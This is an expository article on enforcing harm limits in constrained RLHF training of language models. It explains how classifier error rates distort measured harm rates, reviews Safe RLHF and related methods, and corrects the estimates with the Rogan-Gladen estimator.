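# Estimating harm rates from noisy labels in constrained policy optimisation: measurement error and safety margins

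## How is a limit on harm written into the training of a model?

Constrained policy optimisation trains a model to be as useful as possible while keeping a measure of its harm below a fixed limit. The method comes from safe reinforcement learning, which adds constraints to the usual search for high reward, and researchers have used it on large language models since 2023. A developer might, for example, require that at most 2 in 100 answers be harmful. A model in training produces far more text than people can read, so an automatic labeller counts the harmful answers, and it makes mistakes. Because the training procedure relies on this count, the measured share of harmful answers can be within the limit while the true share is well above it.

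### The constrained problem

The model in training is the *policy*: a rule, written $\pi(y|x)$, that gives each possible output $y$ a probability for each input $x$. For a chatbot the input is a prompt and the output is a whole answer. Every pair of prompt and answer has a *reward* $r(x,y)$, a number for how helpful the answer is, and a *cost* $c(x,y)$, a number for how harmful it is. The simplest cost is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. The average of that cost over the policy's outputs is the *true harm rate* $p$, the share of outputs that are harmful by the standard the developer means to enforce. With a *harm limit* $\alpha$ the problem reads

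$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad p(\pi)\le\alpha .$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest average reward among all policies whose true harm rate is at or below $\alpha$. Most implementations add a term that keeps the policy close to the model it started from.

The rate $p$ depends on both the policy and the set of inputs. The same model may give no harmful replies to homework questions but respond harmfully to a third of the prompts written to trick it. The rate also changes during training, because each update changes the policy that produces the outputs.

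### The multiplier

Gradient-based training improves a single number and has no natural place for a "subject to". The standard remedy, the Lagrangian method, moves the limit into the objective as a penalty with an adjustable weight, the *multiplier* $\lambda$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\lambda\,\bigl(p(\pi)-\alpha\bigr).$$

If a policy is over the limit, the bracket is positive, and a large enough $\lambda$ makes the whole expression arbitrarily bad, so that policy cannot be the solution. If the policy is under the limit, the worst choice of $\lambda$ is zero, which removes the penalty. This assumes that some available policy can get under the limit; the slack is how far under it can get. The multiplier sets how much extra reward a harmful answer must bring to improve the objective. At $\lambda=1.8$, for example, it must bring at least 1.8 more units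 than the harmless answer it replaces.

In practice the training program alternates. It improves the policy for a while at the current price and then adjusts the price:

$$\lambda\ \leftarrow\ \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(q-\alpha)\bigr).$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size and $q$ is the *measured harm rate*, the share of outputs that a *harm classifier* flags. A harm classifier is any automatic system that labels outputs as harmful or harmless, including another language model used as a judge.

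Suppose the limit is 2%, the step size is 10 and the multiplier starts at 1. If the classifier flags 8% of the first batch of outputs, the multiplier rises to 1 + 10 × (0.08 − 0.02) = 1.6, and the next policy update penalises flagged outputs more heavily. The classifier then flags 4% of the second batch, which is still over the limit, so the multiplier rises again, to 1.6 + 10 × (0.04 − 0.02) = 1.8. In the third batch the classifier flags 1%, and the multiplier falls to 1.8 + 10 × (0.01 − 0.02) = 1.7. Taking the maximum with zero prevents a long run of clean batches from making the multiplier negative, which would cause training to reward harm.

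The multiplier settles where $q$ equals $\alpha$, or at zero if the limit never binds. The update does not use the true rate $p$, so a biased classifier moves the policy to the wrong harm rate, and the training curves do not show the error.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought this method to language models. It builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the policy is then trained on the reward model's scores. In ordinary RLHF, annotators choose which answer is better overall, even when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. If a user asks for help in becoming a serial killer, for example, a full answer is more helpful but a refusal is more harmless, so annotators must decide on the spot how to weigh the two.

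Dai and colleagues therefore collected judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Crowdworkers marked a question-answer pair as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, from hate speech to child abuse. They then ranked pairs of answers to the same prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Agreement between annotators was 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, which is better than the 61.65% when they gave one overall preference but still not high. The researchers checked at least a tenth of every batch and accepted it if they agreed with 90% of the labels, so a batch could pass with a tenth of its labels wrong by their own standard.

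From the harmlessness data they trained a *cost model*, a network that gives each answer a harm score instead of a yes-or-no label. For a pair in which $y_w$ is the more harmful answer and $y_l$ the less harmful one, the training loss is

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(s_w C(y_w)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(s_l C(y_l)\bigr),$$

where $C$ is the score, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $s$ is +1 for an answer that the crowdworkers marked harmful and −1 for one they marked harmless. The opening term comes from ordinary preference modelling and only asks that the more harmful answer score higher. It cannot supply a limit, since adding 100 to every score would leave it unchanged. The other terms fix the zero point. A harmful answer with a score of +3 adds about 0.05 to the loss, and the same answer at −3 adds about 3.05, so training pushes harmful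 answers above zero and harmless ones below it. An imaginary borderline answer sits at exactly zero.

On test data, the sign of the first cost model's score matched the crowdworkers' label 95.62% of the time. The rates for the second and third models were 84.54% and 85.88%, so from the second round on, the cost model used for the penalty disagreed with the human labels on about one answer in seven.

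Dai and colleagues wanted a cost at or below zero for every answer to every prompt. Standard reinforcement learning has no easy way to enforce that, so they limited the *mean* cost instead. The threshold for the mean was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the second and third. They update the logarithm of the multiplier $\lambda$, which keeps $\lambda$ positive without a cut-off at zero, and they estimate the mean cost from a moving average of the cost model's outputs. With $\lambda$ at 1 and the mean cost 2 points over the threshold, one first-round step raised $\lambda$ to about 1.02. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same design, adjusting the multiplier from batch averages of a cost model from the same Beaver family, but also puts a ceiling on $\lambda$. If holding the limit needs a larger multiplier than the ceiling allows, the policy stays over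 the limit.

Dai and colleagues compared the moving multiplier with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 5 and above, or 0.5 and below, improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still scored lower than the moving multiplier on both helpfulness and harmlessness, as judged by GPT-4.

The researchers ran the whole procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. In each round they sampled answers from the latest model, had people label them, trained new reward and cost models and fine-tuned the policy. Before the second and third rounds, they also tried to provoke harmful answers from the current model and added the prompts that succeeded to the training prompts. On an evaluation set, crowdworkers marked 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers as harmful, compared with 2.45% of answers from the final model, Beaver-v3. In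 head-to-head comparisons by human raters, the final model gained about 364 Elo points (the rating scale used in chess) on helpfulness and 238 on harmlessness.

The drop is large, and because it was measured with human labels, it is better evidence than a fall in the cost score would be. But the evaluation prompts covered the 14 harm categories and included successful attacks, so 2.45% does not estimate the harm rate in ordinary use. The limit applied to the mean cost, and nobody set one for the harm rate.

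### A limit on the mean cost does not limit the harm rate

A limit on mean cost can hold at very different rates of harm, because very safe answers offset harmful ones in the average. Suppose a positive score means an answer is harmful, and the limit on the mean is zero. If 10% of a policy's answers score +9 and 90% score −1, the mean is 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, so the policy meets the limit even though one answer in ten is harmful. If 90% score +1 and 10% score −9, the mean is still zero, but nine answers in ten are harmful.

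Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation" and found it in trained models. The Safe RLHF model built on Alpaca-7B had a mean cost of −12.50 on their test prompts, but 9.42% of its answers scored above zero. When they applied Safe RLHF to Llama3.2-3B, the mean cost was −6.92 and 23.26% of answers scored above zero. GPT-4, grading a partly different set of prompts, judged only 51.16% and 45.91% of the two models' answers safe. Some of the difference between the two measures comes from the grader and the prompts, since GPT-4 also judged fewer of Alpaca-7B's answers safe before Safe RLHF (23.74%, against 43.99% by the cost model), but both measures found many harmful answers despite the low mean costs.

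The paper's fix is to replace every negative cost with zero before averaging, so that very safe answers cannot offset harmful ones. The share of answers with a cost at or below zero rose to 96.08% for the Alpaca model and 91.46% for the Llama model.

When no score can fall below zero, a limit on the mean score bounds the share of dangerous cases, but only loosely. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove that a limit $\mu$ on the mean of such scores is compatible with a share $\alpha$ of cases above a danger threshold $\tau$ whenever $\alpha\tau<\mu$. They prove this by putting a share $\alpha$ of the cases just above the threshold and all the others at zero. With a mean limit of 1 and a danger threshold of 5, just under 20% of cases can be dangerous. That is roughly the maximum, because the share of non-negative scores above $\tau$ can never exceed $\mu/\tau$. On a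 scale like that of Safe RLHF, where safe answers score below zero, this bound no longer holds.

Entesari and Fazlyab give one reason not to limit the harm rate directly, although that would be the cleanest solution. They train a model by following the slope of a loss, but a yes-or-no count of violations is a step function, which is flat almost everywhere, so its slope gives no direction. They instead limit the average of a ramp function that is never below the step, which guarantees that the violation rate also stays within the limit. With their settings, a case exactly at the threshold counts as one violation and a case well past it may count as three, so the method errs on the side of caution. They also suggest adding a constant buffer to the measured violation to absorb the noise of small batches, which is the simplest form of safety margin.

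This obstacle mostly disappears in reinforcement learning. The algorithm raises or lowers the probability of sampled outputs according to their scores and never needs the slope of the score, so the cost can be 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, and its mean is the harm rate. However, a mildly rude answer and a recipe for poison then receive the same cost. Graded scores seem to help in practice. When Dai and colleagues replaced their cost model with the raw outputs of a safety classifier, harmlessness improved much less.

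A limit on a rate also covers only the event that it counts. Entesari and Fazlyab set a limit of 5%, but the event they count is a fall in the probability of a known safe answer, relative to the starting model. In one experiment they fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-4B on data that was half harmful. A moderation classifier flagged the model's answers to 35.0% of held-out harmful prompts before the fine-tuning and 34.0% afterwards, so the method achieved its aim of stopping the model from getting worse. Similarly, *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) requires the trained policy to put no more probability on high-cost outputs than a reference policy does, at every level of cost. If the reference policy had a harm rate of 30%, the constraint would therefore permit a rate of 30% in the trained policy.

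### Where the error comes in

Even if a developer avoids all of this, sets the cost to 1 or 0, and limits the rate of exactly the harm that matters, the training program still receives $q$, never $p$. Error enters at four places.

- Finite samples: 200 outputs from a policy with a true harm rate of 2% contain four harmful ones on average, but a given batch may easily hold two or six.
- Wrong labels: the classifier misses some harmful outputs and flags some harmless ones, and a larger batch does nothing to correct it.
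- Selection among candidate policies: a developer who trains twenty versions and keeps the one with the lowest measured harm will tend to keep one whose errors happened to be flattering.
- Change in the inputs or the policy: users send prompts unlike those in the test, or further training alters the outputs, and error rates from the old outputs need not hold for the new ones.

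## What happens when the limit is enforced on a classifier's labels?

Two numbers describe a harm classifier's errors. The *true positive rate* (TPR, also called recall) is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. A perfect classifier has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0. For any other classifier, these two numbers determine how far the measured harm rate is from the true one.

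### The converted limit

Take 10,000 outputs from a policy with a true harm rate of 1%, and a classifier with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.02. Of the 100 harmful outputs the classifier flags 90. Of the 9,900 harmless ones it flags 198. That makes 288 flags and a measured harm rate of 2.88%, although fewer than a third of the flags are correct. In general

$$q=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot p+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-p)=\mathrm{FPR}+(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,p .$$

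As $p$ rises from 0 to 1, $q$ moves in a straight line from FPR to TPR. So if TPR is larger than FPR, a policy meets the limit $p\le\alpha$ exactly when

$$q\le\alpha'=\mathrm{FPR}+(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,\alpha .$$

Here $\alpha'$ is the *converted limit*, the number that the training program should compare with $q$.

The running example uses the classifier above and a harm limit of 1%. A completely harmless policy has a measured harm rate of 2%, and a policy exactly at the limit has a measured rate of 2.88%. If a developer enters the intended 1% in the training program, no policy can meet the limit. The correct setting is 2.88%, although it looks almost three times too lax.

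A classifier with a TPR of 0.50 and an FPR of 0.001 causes the opposite problem. The limit $q\le 1\%$ is now easy to meet, but a policy with a measured harm rate of 1% has a true harm rate of (0.01 − 0.001) / 0.499, or about 1.8%.

| Classifier | TPR | FPR | $q$ of a harmless policy | Converted limit for α = 1% | True harm rate when $q$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.90 | 0.02 | 2% | 2.88% | impossible |
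| Low-recall classifier | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.60% | 1.80% |

The identity still holds if the classifier is much worse on some outputs than on others, provided that TPR and FPR are averages over the outputs this policy produces. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, work this out for the image-sharing platform Pinterest. They measure the share of views that go to forbidden content, so each post counts in proportion to its views. The error rates need the same weighting, and a test set assembled for convenience gives the wrong rates. The same problem arises when a language model's developer takes TPR and FPR from a public benchmark.

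### Rare harm

Dobi and colleagues also asked how large the distortion is relative to the quantity itself. Rearranging the identity gives

$$\frac{q-p}{p}=\frac{\mathrm{FPR}}{p}-(1-\mathrm{TPR}+\mathrm{FPR}).$$

Missed harm affects only the second term, which stays below 1 for any classifier better than chance. The false positive rate is divided by $p$, so its effect grows without limit as harm becomes rarer. At a true rate of 0.1%, a classifier with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.1% reports about 0.19%, an overstatement of 90%, and about half of its flags are wrong. Doubling the FPR at this harm rate shifts the relative error up by about 100 percentage points, while lowering the TPR from 0.90 to 0.50 shifts it down by 40 points at any harm rate.

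False positives and false negatives cancel out when the true harm rate is FPR / (1 − TPR + FPR). The measured rate is too high below this point and too low above it. The crossing point is 16.7% for the running example, far above any limit a developer would choose. It is 0.2% for the low-recall classifier, so the measured rate is too low when the true rate is at a limit of 1%.

At Pinterest, a language model labels the sampled posts, and Dobi and colleagues tune its prompts for a low FPR while keeping recall above a minimum. They also compared several models and prompts with a single human reviewer, treating subject experts' labels as the truth. In one policy area, the automatic labellers' FPR ranged from 2.7 percentage points below the human's to 4.5 points above, and their recall from 14 points below to 4 above. When harm is rare, a change in FPR changes the measured harm rate $q$ by almost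 the same amount. Replacing one of these labellers with another could therefore move $q$ by about 7 points without any change in the policy, which is seven times the limit in the running example. The expert-labelled set may be harder to label than ordinary traffic, in which case the differences in daily use are smaller.

Because false positives dominate, a classifier that hardly ever flags anything would remove the overstatement, but it would also remove most of the information. As the true harm rate goes from 0 to 1, $q$ goes from FPR to TPR, so if both are near zero, $q$ barely changes.

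*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a deployed chatbot that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automatic gate passes or fails each test conversation. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged none, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as orders placed without a clear confirmation. In another batch, the gate caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that people found.

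A perfect score from such a gate is only weak evidence that the defect rate is low. Zero flags in 100 conversations are compatible with a true flag rate of up to 3.7%, at 95% confidence. If the gate catches a fifth of defective conversations and never raises a false alarm, a 3.7% flag rate corresponds to a defect rate of about 18%. If the gate catches no defective conversations, its score puts no upper limit on the defect rate.

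The case is weaker evidence about how well language models notice problems. The gate failed a conversation only when the chatbot hung, crashed or broke a hard-coded check, and nobody had connected it to the language-model judge that scored the same conversations. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but these notes could not affect the gate's verdict. It also had only three scoring categories, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about confirmations and shopping carts under "brand voice". Zhang and colleagues studied a single chatbot, did not measure the gate's false alarms, and deliberately overrepresented troublesome situations in the test conversations. The failure still matters for enforcing a harm limit, because a harm classifier with no category for some kind of harm has a TPR of roughly zero for it.

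### The multiplier under bias and noise

Suppose TPR and FPR stay fixed while the policy changes. Differentiating the identity with respect to the policy's parameters then gives

$$\nabla q=(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,\nabla p .$$

Any update that lowers measured harm also lowers true harm, at 0.88 times the speed in the running example and about half the speed with the low-recall classifier. So the penalty pushes the policy in the right direction even when the labels are poor.

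The factor TPR − FPR also appears in research on noisy rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn to solve problems using an automatic checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. In its mathematical model, wrong answers die out when TPR − FPR is positive and take over when it is negative. Noise otherwise changes only the speed at which this happens. Rad, Filom and colleagues tested this by training Qwen-2.5-3B, a small language model, on Python tasks with artificially corrupted rewards. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when TPR − FPR was positive and fell when it was negative. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) suggests that the lost speed may be recoverable. It flipped the reward on 10% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, then rescaled the rewards to correct for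 the two flip rates. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the results came close to those of training on clean rewards.

That reassurance does not carry over to a harm limit. Someone who wants as few wrong answers as possible is looking for the bottom of the line, and a line with positive slope has its bottom at the same place whatever the slope is. A developer with a harm limit wants to stop at a particular height. Putting the identity into the penalty shows where training stops instead:

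$$\lambda\,(q-\alpha)=\lambda\,(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\left(p-\frac{\alpha-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}\right).$$

Training on the classifier's labels is thus the same as training on perfect labels with a smaller multiplier and a different limit, given by the fraction on the right. With the low-recall classifier and $\alpha=1\%$, this limit is 1.8%. In the running example it is −1.1%, a negative harm rate.

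An adaptive multiplier corrects the first change by itself. If the right penalty for a harmful output is 2 units of reward and the classifier passes on only half of any penalty, the multiplier settles near 4. It cannot correct the second change, because it adjusts until $q$, rather than $p$, meets the limit.

When FPR exceeds the supplied limit, $q$ can never fall to that limit. In the running example with the unconverted limit of 1%, $q$ is at least 2%, so with a step size of 10 each update raises the multiplier by at least 0.1 on average. After 1,000 updates the multiplier has risen by at least 100, and a harmful output must bring at least 88 extra units of reward to be worth producing. By then the program will trade away almost any amount of usefulness for a tiny reduction in harm. The multiplier rises even faster when the updates are applied to its logarithm, as in Safe RLHF.

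A developer can see this happening because measured harm stays near 2%, the multiplier keeps climbing and helpfulness collapses. With the low-recall classifier, however, measured harm settles at 1% and the multiplier levels off, so the run looks successful even though the true harm rate is 1.8%.

Random error in the batches does much less damage. For a policy that measures 2.88% on average, the rate in a batch of 200 outputs has a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points, so chance alone moves the multiplier by about 0.12 per update. Over 400 updates these errors mostly cancel, and the average error has a standard deviation of about 0.06 points, while the bias remains 1.88 points.

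The update rule turns this into a bound. Each update adds at least $\eta$ times the measured excess to the multiplier, so after $T$ updates

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat q_t-\alpha')\ \le\ \frac{\lambda_T-\lambda_0}{\eta\,T},$$

where $\hat q_t$ is the measured rate in batch $t$. If the multiplier went from 1 to 3 over 400 updates with a step size of 10, the average measured rate was at most 0.05 points above the converted limit. This is a statement about the average over the run, so the final policy may still be well above it. The cancellation also fails near zero, where the multiplier can move up by chance but not down. There the noise adds a little penalty that the policy has not earned, which errs on the side of caution.

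### A fixed penalty in place of a multiplier

A runaway multiplier is impossible if the weight never changes. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, fix the weight in advance and charge the penalty only when the policy is over the limit:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\lambda\,\max\bigl(0,\ \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]-d\bigr).$$

Here $c$ is a learned cost between 0 and 1, and $d$ is the limit on its mean. The penalty is called *rectified* because it replaces negative values with zero. If the mean cost in a small batch is above $d$, the program adds the harm penalty to the update at full weight. Otherwise, it trains on the reward alone.

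According to the paper's theorem, the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ if $\lambda\ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. A policy further over the limit would lose more to the penalty than it could gain in reward. The proof compares the best policy with one that meets the limit, and assumes that the second policy's reward is at least zero. But the theorem allows rewards down to $-R_{\max}$, and for those $\lambda$ must be at least $2R_{\max}/\epsilon$.

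Either condition requires a much larger penalty weight than the one in use. If rewards range from −10 to 10 and the developer tolerates an excess of 0.1 percentage points, the weight has to be 20,000. Pandit and colleagues trained with a weight of 20. At that weight, the corrected theorem guarantees only that the excess is at most 1, which rules nothing out because the rate itself cannot exceed 1. They acknowledge that they use a moderate weight and no information about $R_{\max}$, so the evidence for their method has to come from experiments.

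The theorem concerns the learned cost. If the cost model fails to flag a kind of harm, a policy that produces a lot of that harm still counts as feasible under the theorem. The "certifiable" in the title refers to the optimisation step, which does not correct the cost model's errors.

Much of the paper is about those errors. It criticises Safe RLHF for training its cost model partly on comparisons. When two harmless answers are paired, the comparison raises the cost of the slightly worse one, possibly above zero and into the harmful range. In a toy calculation by Pandit and colleagues, $K$ answers give $K(K-1)/2$ pairs but only $K$ labels. With five answers, there are twice as many comparisons as labels, and a harmless answer ends up with a cost of about +0.1 when the safer answer in its pair has a cost of −0.9.

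The calculation proves less than is claimed. In the Safe RLHF loss, every comparison comes with a label term for each of the two answers, so an answer never has more comparisons than labels. When the numbers are equal, the same equation gives the slightly worse answer half the safer one's score, so its score is −0.45 here and always below zero.

The measurements are more persuasive than the toy example. On 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data, the Safe RLHF cost model flagged all 534 harmful answers but also 422 of the 466 harmless ones, so its TPR is 1 and its FPR is 0.906. A policy that did no harm would have a measured harm rate of 90.6%, and the converted limit for a true rate of 1% would be 90.7%. Pandit and colleagues then trained their own kind of cost model on the same training data, using only harmful-or-harmless labels and no comparisons. It missed 8 harmful answers and flagged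 22 harmless ones.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the much higher accuracy that Dai and colleagues reported for their cost models. The model version, the cut-off score or the sample must differ. Some of the false alarms have a visible cause, though. When a model was asked for help getting into government databases, it refused and called the idea "dangerous and unethical", but the Safe RLHF cost model rated the refusal as harmful. Such errors matter for training because a policy usually lowers its measured harm by refusing. If the classifier flags refusals too, even a model that refuses everything may not get under the limit.

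The better cost model would still need a converted limit. With a TPR of 0.985 and an FPR of 0.047, it would flag 5.7% of answers from a policy whose true harm rate is 1%. Labels and harm also differed for the finished policy. On 1,000 test prompts, the cost model flagged 102 of the policy's answers and passed 898. Human experts judged 56 of the passed answers harmful, so the true harm rate was between 5.6%, if none of the flagged answers were harmful, and 15.8%, if all of them were.

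The researchers trained a model with each of the four combinations of labels and penalty to separate their effects. They tested each model on the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench, a public set of attempts to provoke harmful answers. People and WildGuard, a safety classifier not used in training, each labelled the answers.

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe (human) | Safe and helpful (human) | Safe (WildGuard) |
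|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | adaptive multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | fixed, rectified | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| Pandit and colleagues | adaptive multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| Pandit and colleagues | fixed, rectified | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

Better labels alone added 14 points of safety and the new penalty alone added 10.5, while the two together added 34.5. In a separate test on 1,172 prompts, human raters preferred the full method to Safe RLHF on harmlessness in 59% of comparisons and on helpfulness in 54%, counting each tie as half a win. The lead on harmlessness is modest, which suggests that the large gains on JailbreakBench are partly specific to attacks. The new cost model was trained largely on such attacks and on harmless answers containing alarming words.

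It is less clear that the rectified form of the penalty produced the results in its row, because a heavier penalty would probably make the model safer in either form. The row used a fixed weight of 20. When the researchers let the weight vary between 3 and 10 in another trial of the new method, many answers to attacks stayed harmful. At a fixed weight of 30, every answer scored as safe, but many were much less helpful.

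The last column is also evidence against the assumption of fixed error rates. WildGuard labelled more answers harmful than the human labellers did for the first three policies, and fewer for the fourth. Between the third and fourth policies, the harm rate fell by 20.5 points according to the human labels and by 25.5 points according to WildGuard's. If TPR and FPR were fixed, the measured rate could not fall by more than the true rate, so unless the difference is due to chance, WildGuard's error rates changed with the policy.

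### Noise under a rectified penalty

A rectified penalty reacts differently to random error. Suppose a policy sits exactly at the enforced limit and the batch average has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Half of the batches come out above the limit by chance, by $0.8\sigma$ on average, and the other half come out below it. Under an ordinary multiplier the two halves cancel. Here the batches below the limit contribute zero, so the expected value of the rectified term is $0.5\times0.8\sigma$, or more exactly, for normally distributed noise $e$,

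$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,e)\bigr]=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.4\,\sigma .$$

A policy that meets the limit exactly therefore incurs a penalty of about $0.4\,\lambda\sigma$ from noise alone. The penalty falls to $0.08\,\lambda\sigma$ when the policy is one standard deviation inside the limit, and to $0.01\,\lambda\sigma$ at two. Noise thus creates an unintended safety margin whose size depends on the batch size.

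In the running example, this accidental margin can be as large as the whole gap between a harmless policy and one at the limit. That gap is only 0.88 points of measured harm, while the standard deviation in a batch of 200 is 1.2 points. Even with the limit correctly converted to 2.88%, a policy that does no harm triggers the penalty in about one batch in five. Batches of 5,000 would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.24 points.

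The noise makes training stricter, but a bias can still make it stricter or looser overall. If the developer enforces $q\le1\%$ with the low-recall classifier, the penalty switches off once true harm falls below 1.8%, ignoring noise. In the running example, the same limit almost never switches the penalty off, so a weight of 20 becomes a constant penalty of 17.6 units of reward per harmful output. Training stays stable, but the limit no longer controls the final harm rate, which depends instead on how much reward harmful answers bring.

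### Cost-model error in a proof

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* leaves the cost model's error out of its training guarantee, but *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) includes it. The method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It first trains one model on helpfulness comparisons. It then trains the policy on harm comparisons, using the first model for information about reward, and adjusts a multiplier between rounds.

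In the version that the proof covers, people supply the measurement for the multiplier. After each of $K$ rounds, the program samples $N$ answers from the current policy and asks for $M$ judgements of "safe" or "unsafe" on each. It converts the share of "unsafe" votes into a cost score, averages the scores and updates the multiplier, which has to stay between 0 and a ceiling. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the mean true cost of the resulting policy exceeds the limit by no more than a constant times

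$$\frac{C}{\sqrt K}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log(K/\delta)}{N}}+W\sqrt{\frac{\log(\cdots)}{M}}+E_{\text{cost}}+\frac{E_{\text{reward}}}{\rho}.$$

$C$ is the largest possible cost, $W$ is another constant that depends on $C$, and $\rho$ is half the ceiling on the multiplier. This form assumes that the multiplier starts at a value comparable to $\rho$. Halving the contribution from sampled answers takes four times as many answers, and halving the contribution from votes takes four times as many votes. $E_{\text{cost}}$ and $E_{\text{reward}}$ are the errors in what the method infers from the comparisons. More training rounds or votes do not reduce these errors, which shrink only if the comparison data cover the answers that the trained policy gives.

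The proof assumes that the chance of an "unsafe" vote depends only on the answer's true cost, so votes can be noisy but not biased. If all annotators overlook the same kind of harm, every term in the bound can go to zero while that harm remains. The guarantee also applies to a policy drawn at random from the $K$ rounds, so it covers the average over the run, much like the bound on the average measured rate under an adaptive multiplier.

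The bound's numerical value is useless for language, because $E_{\text{cost}}$ contains the square root of the number of possible prompt-answer pairs. With a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, there are about $10^{90}$ possible answers of 20 pieces, and any set of comparisons covers at most a tiny fraction of them. The proof does establish which errors contribute to the violation and which kind of data reduces each one.

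Du and colleagues set the multiplier's ceiling at $2\rho$, where $\rho$ is at least the reward given up by moving from the best permitted policy to a known safe one, divided by the safe policy's slack. When a classifier replaces the human votes, it multiplies the measured slack by TPR − FPR, so the multiplier must be 1/(TPR − FPR) times as large to have the same effect. If TPR − FPR is below one half, the ceiling may be too low to hold the policy to the limit, even if the developer has converted the limit correctly.

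Their experiments don't use the human votes, which they found too expensive to collect during training. One version keeps the multiplier fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4. The other updates it using a published cost model from the Safe RLHF project. The proof's assumption of unbiased votes does not extend to that model. On the Safe RLHF test prompts, the adaptive version did better than the fixed ones but worse than Beaver-v3. A reward model and a different cost model from the same project provided the scores for this comparison, so neither training nor testing would have revealed an error that the two cost models share.

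## How can the true harm rate be estimated from noisy labels?

Solving the identity $q=\mathrm{FPR}+(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,p$ for $p$ gives an estimate of the true harm rate:

$$\hat p=\frac{\hat q-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

The hats mark quantities estimated from data. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) shows that the share of positive results from an imperfect test is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gives the correction.

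*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues) applies the estimator to HIV tests of 225 pregnant participants in an East African survey, of whom 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the same rapid test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given a false positive for 1 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from estimating the false positive rate from only 32 people. Without the one false positive, the estimate would have been about 5.7%.

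### Most of the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate

For a harm classifier, TPR and FPR come from a *calibration set*, a collection of outputs that carry both the classifier's label and a *reference label*, a careful human label that counts as the truth. Suppose that the classifier of the running example labels 100,000 outputs of a policy and flags 2.6% of them. In the calibration set it flags 180 of 200 harmful outputs and 40 of 2,000 harmless ones, so TPR is 0.90, FPR is 0.02 and

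$$\hat p=\frac{0.026-0.02}{0.90-0.02}\approx0.68\%.$$

This is below the harm limit of 1%. But all three inputs are estimates, and a different random sample would have given slightly different values. The delta method multiplies the variance of each input by the squared slope of $\hat p$ with respect to that input, and adds the results:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)\approx\frac{1}{(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})^2}\left[\frac{\hat q(1-\hat q)}{n}+\hat p^2\,\frac{\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{m_1}+(1-\hat p)^2\,\frac{\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{m_0}\right].$$

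Here $n$ is the number of judged outputs, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of harmful and harmless outputs in the calibration set. Edwards and colleagues say the formula is already in the 1978 paper.

| Source of error | Data | Standard error it causes in $\hat p$ | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured harm rate | 100,000 judged outputs | 0.06 points | 2.5% |
| TPR | 200 harmful reference labels | 0.02 points | 0.2% |
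| FPR | 2,000 harmless reference labels | 0.35 points | 97.2% |
| All three | | 0.36 points | 100% |

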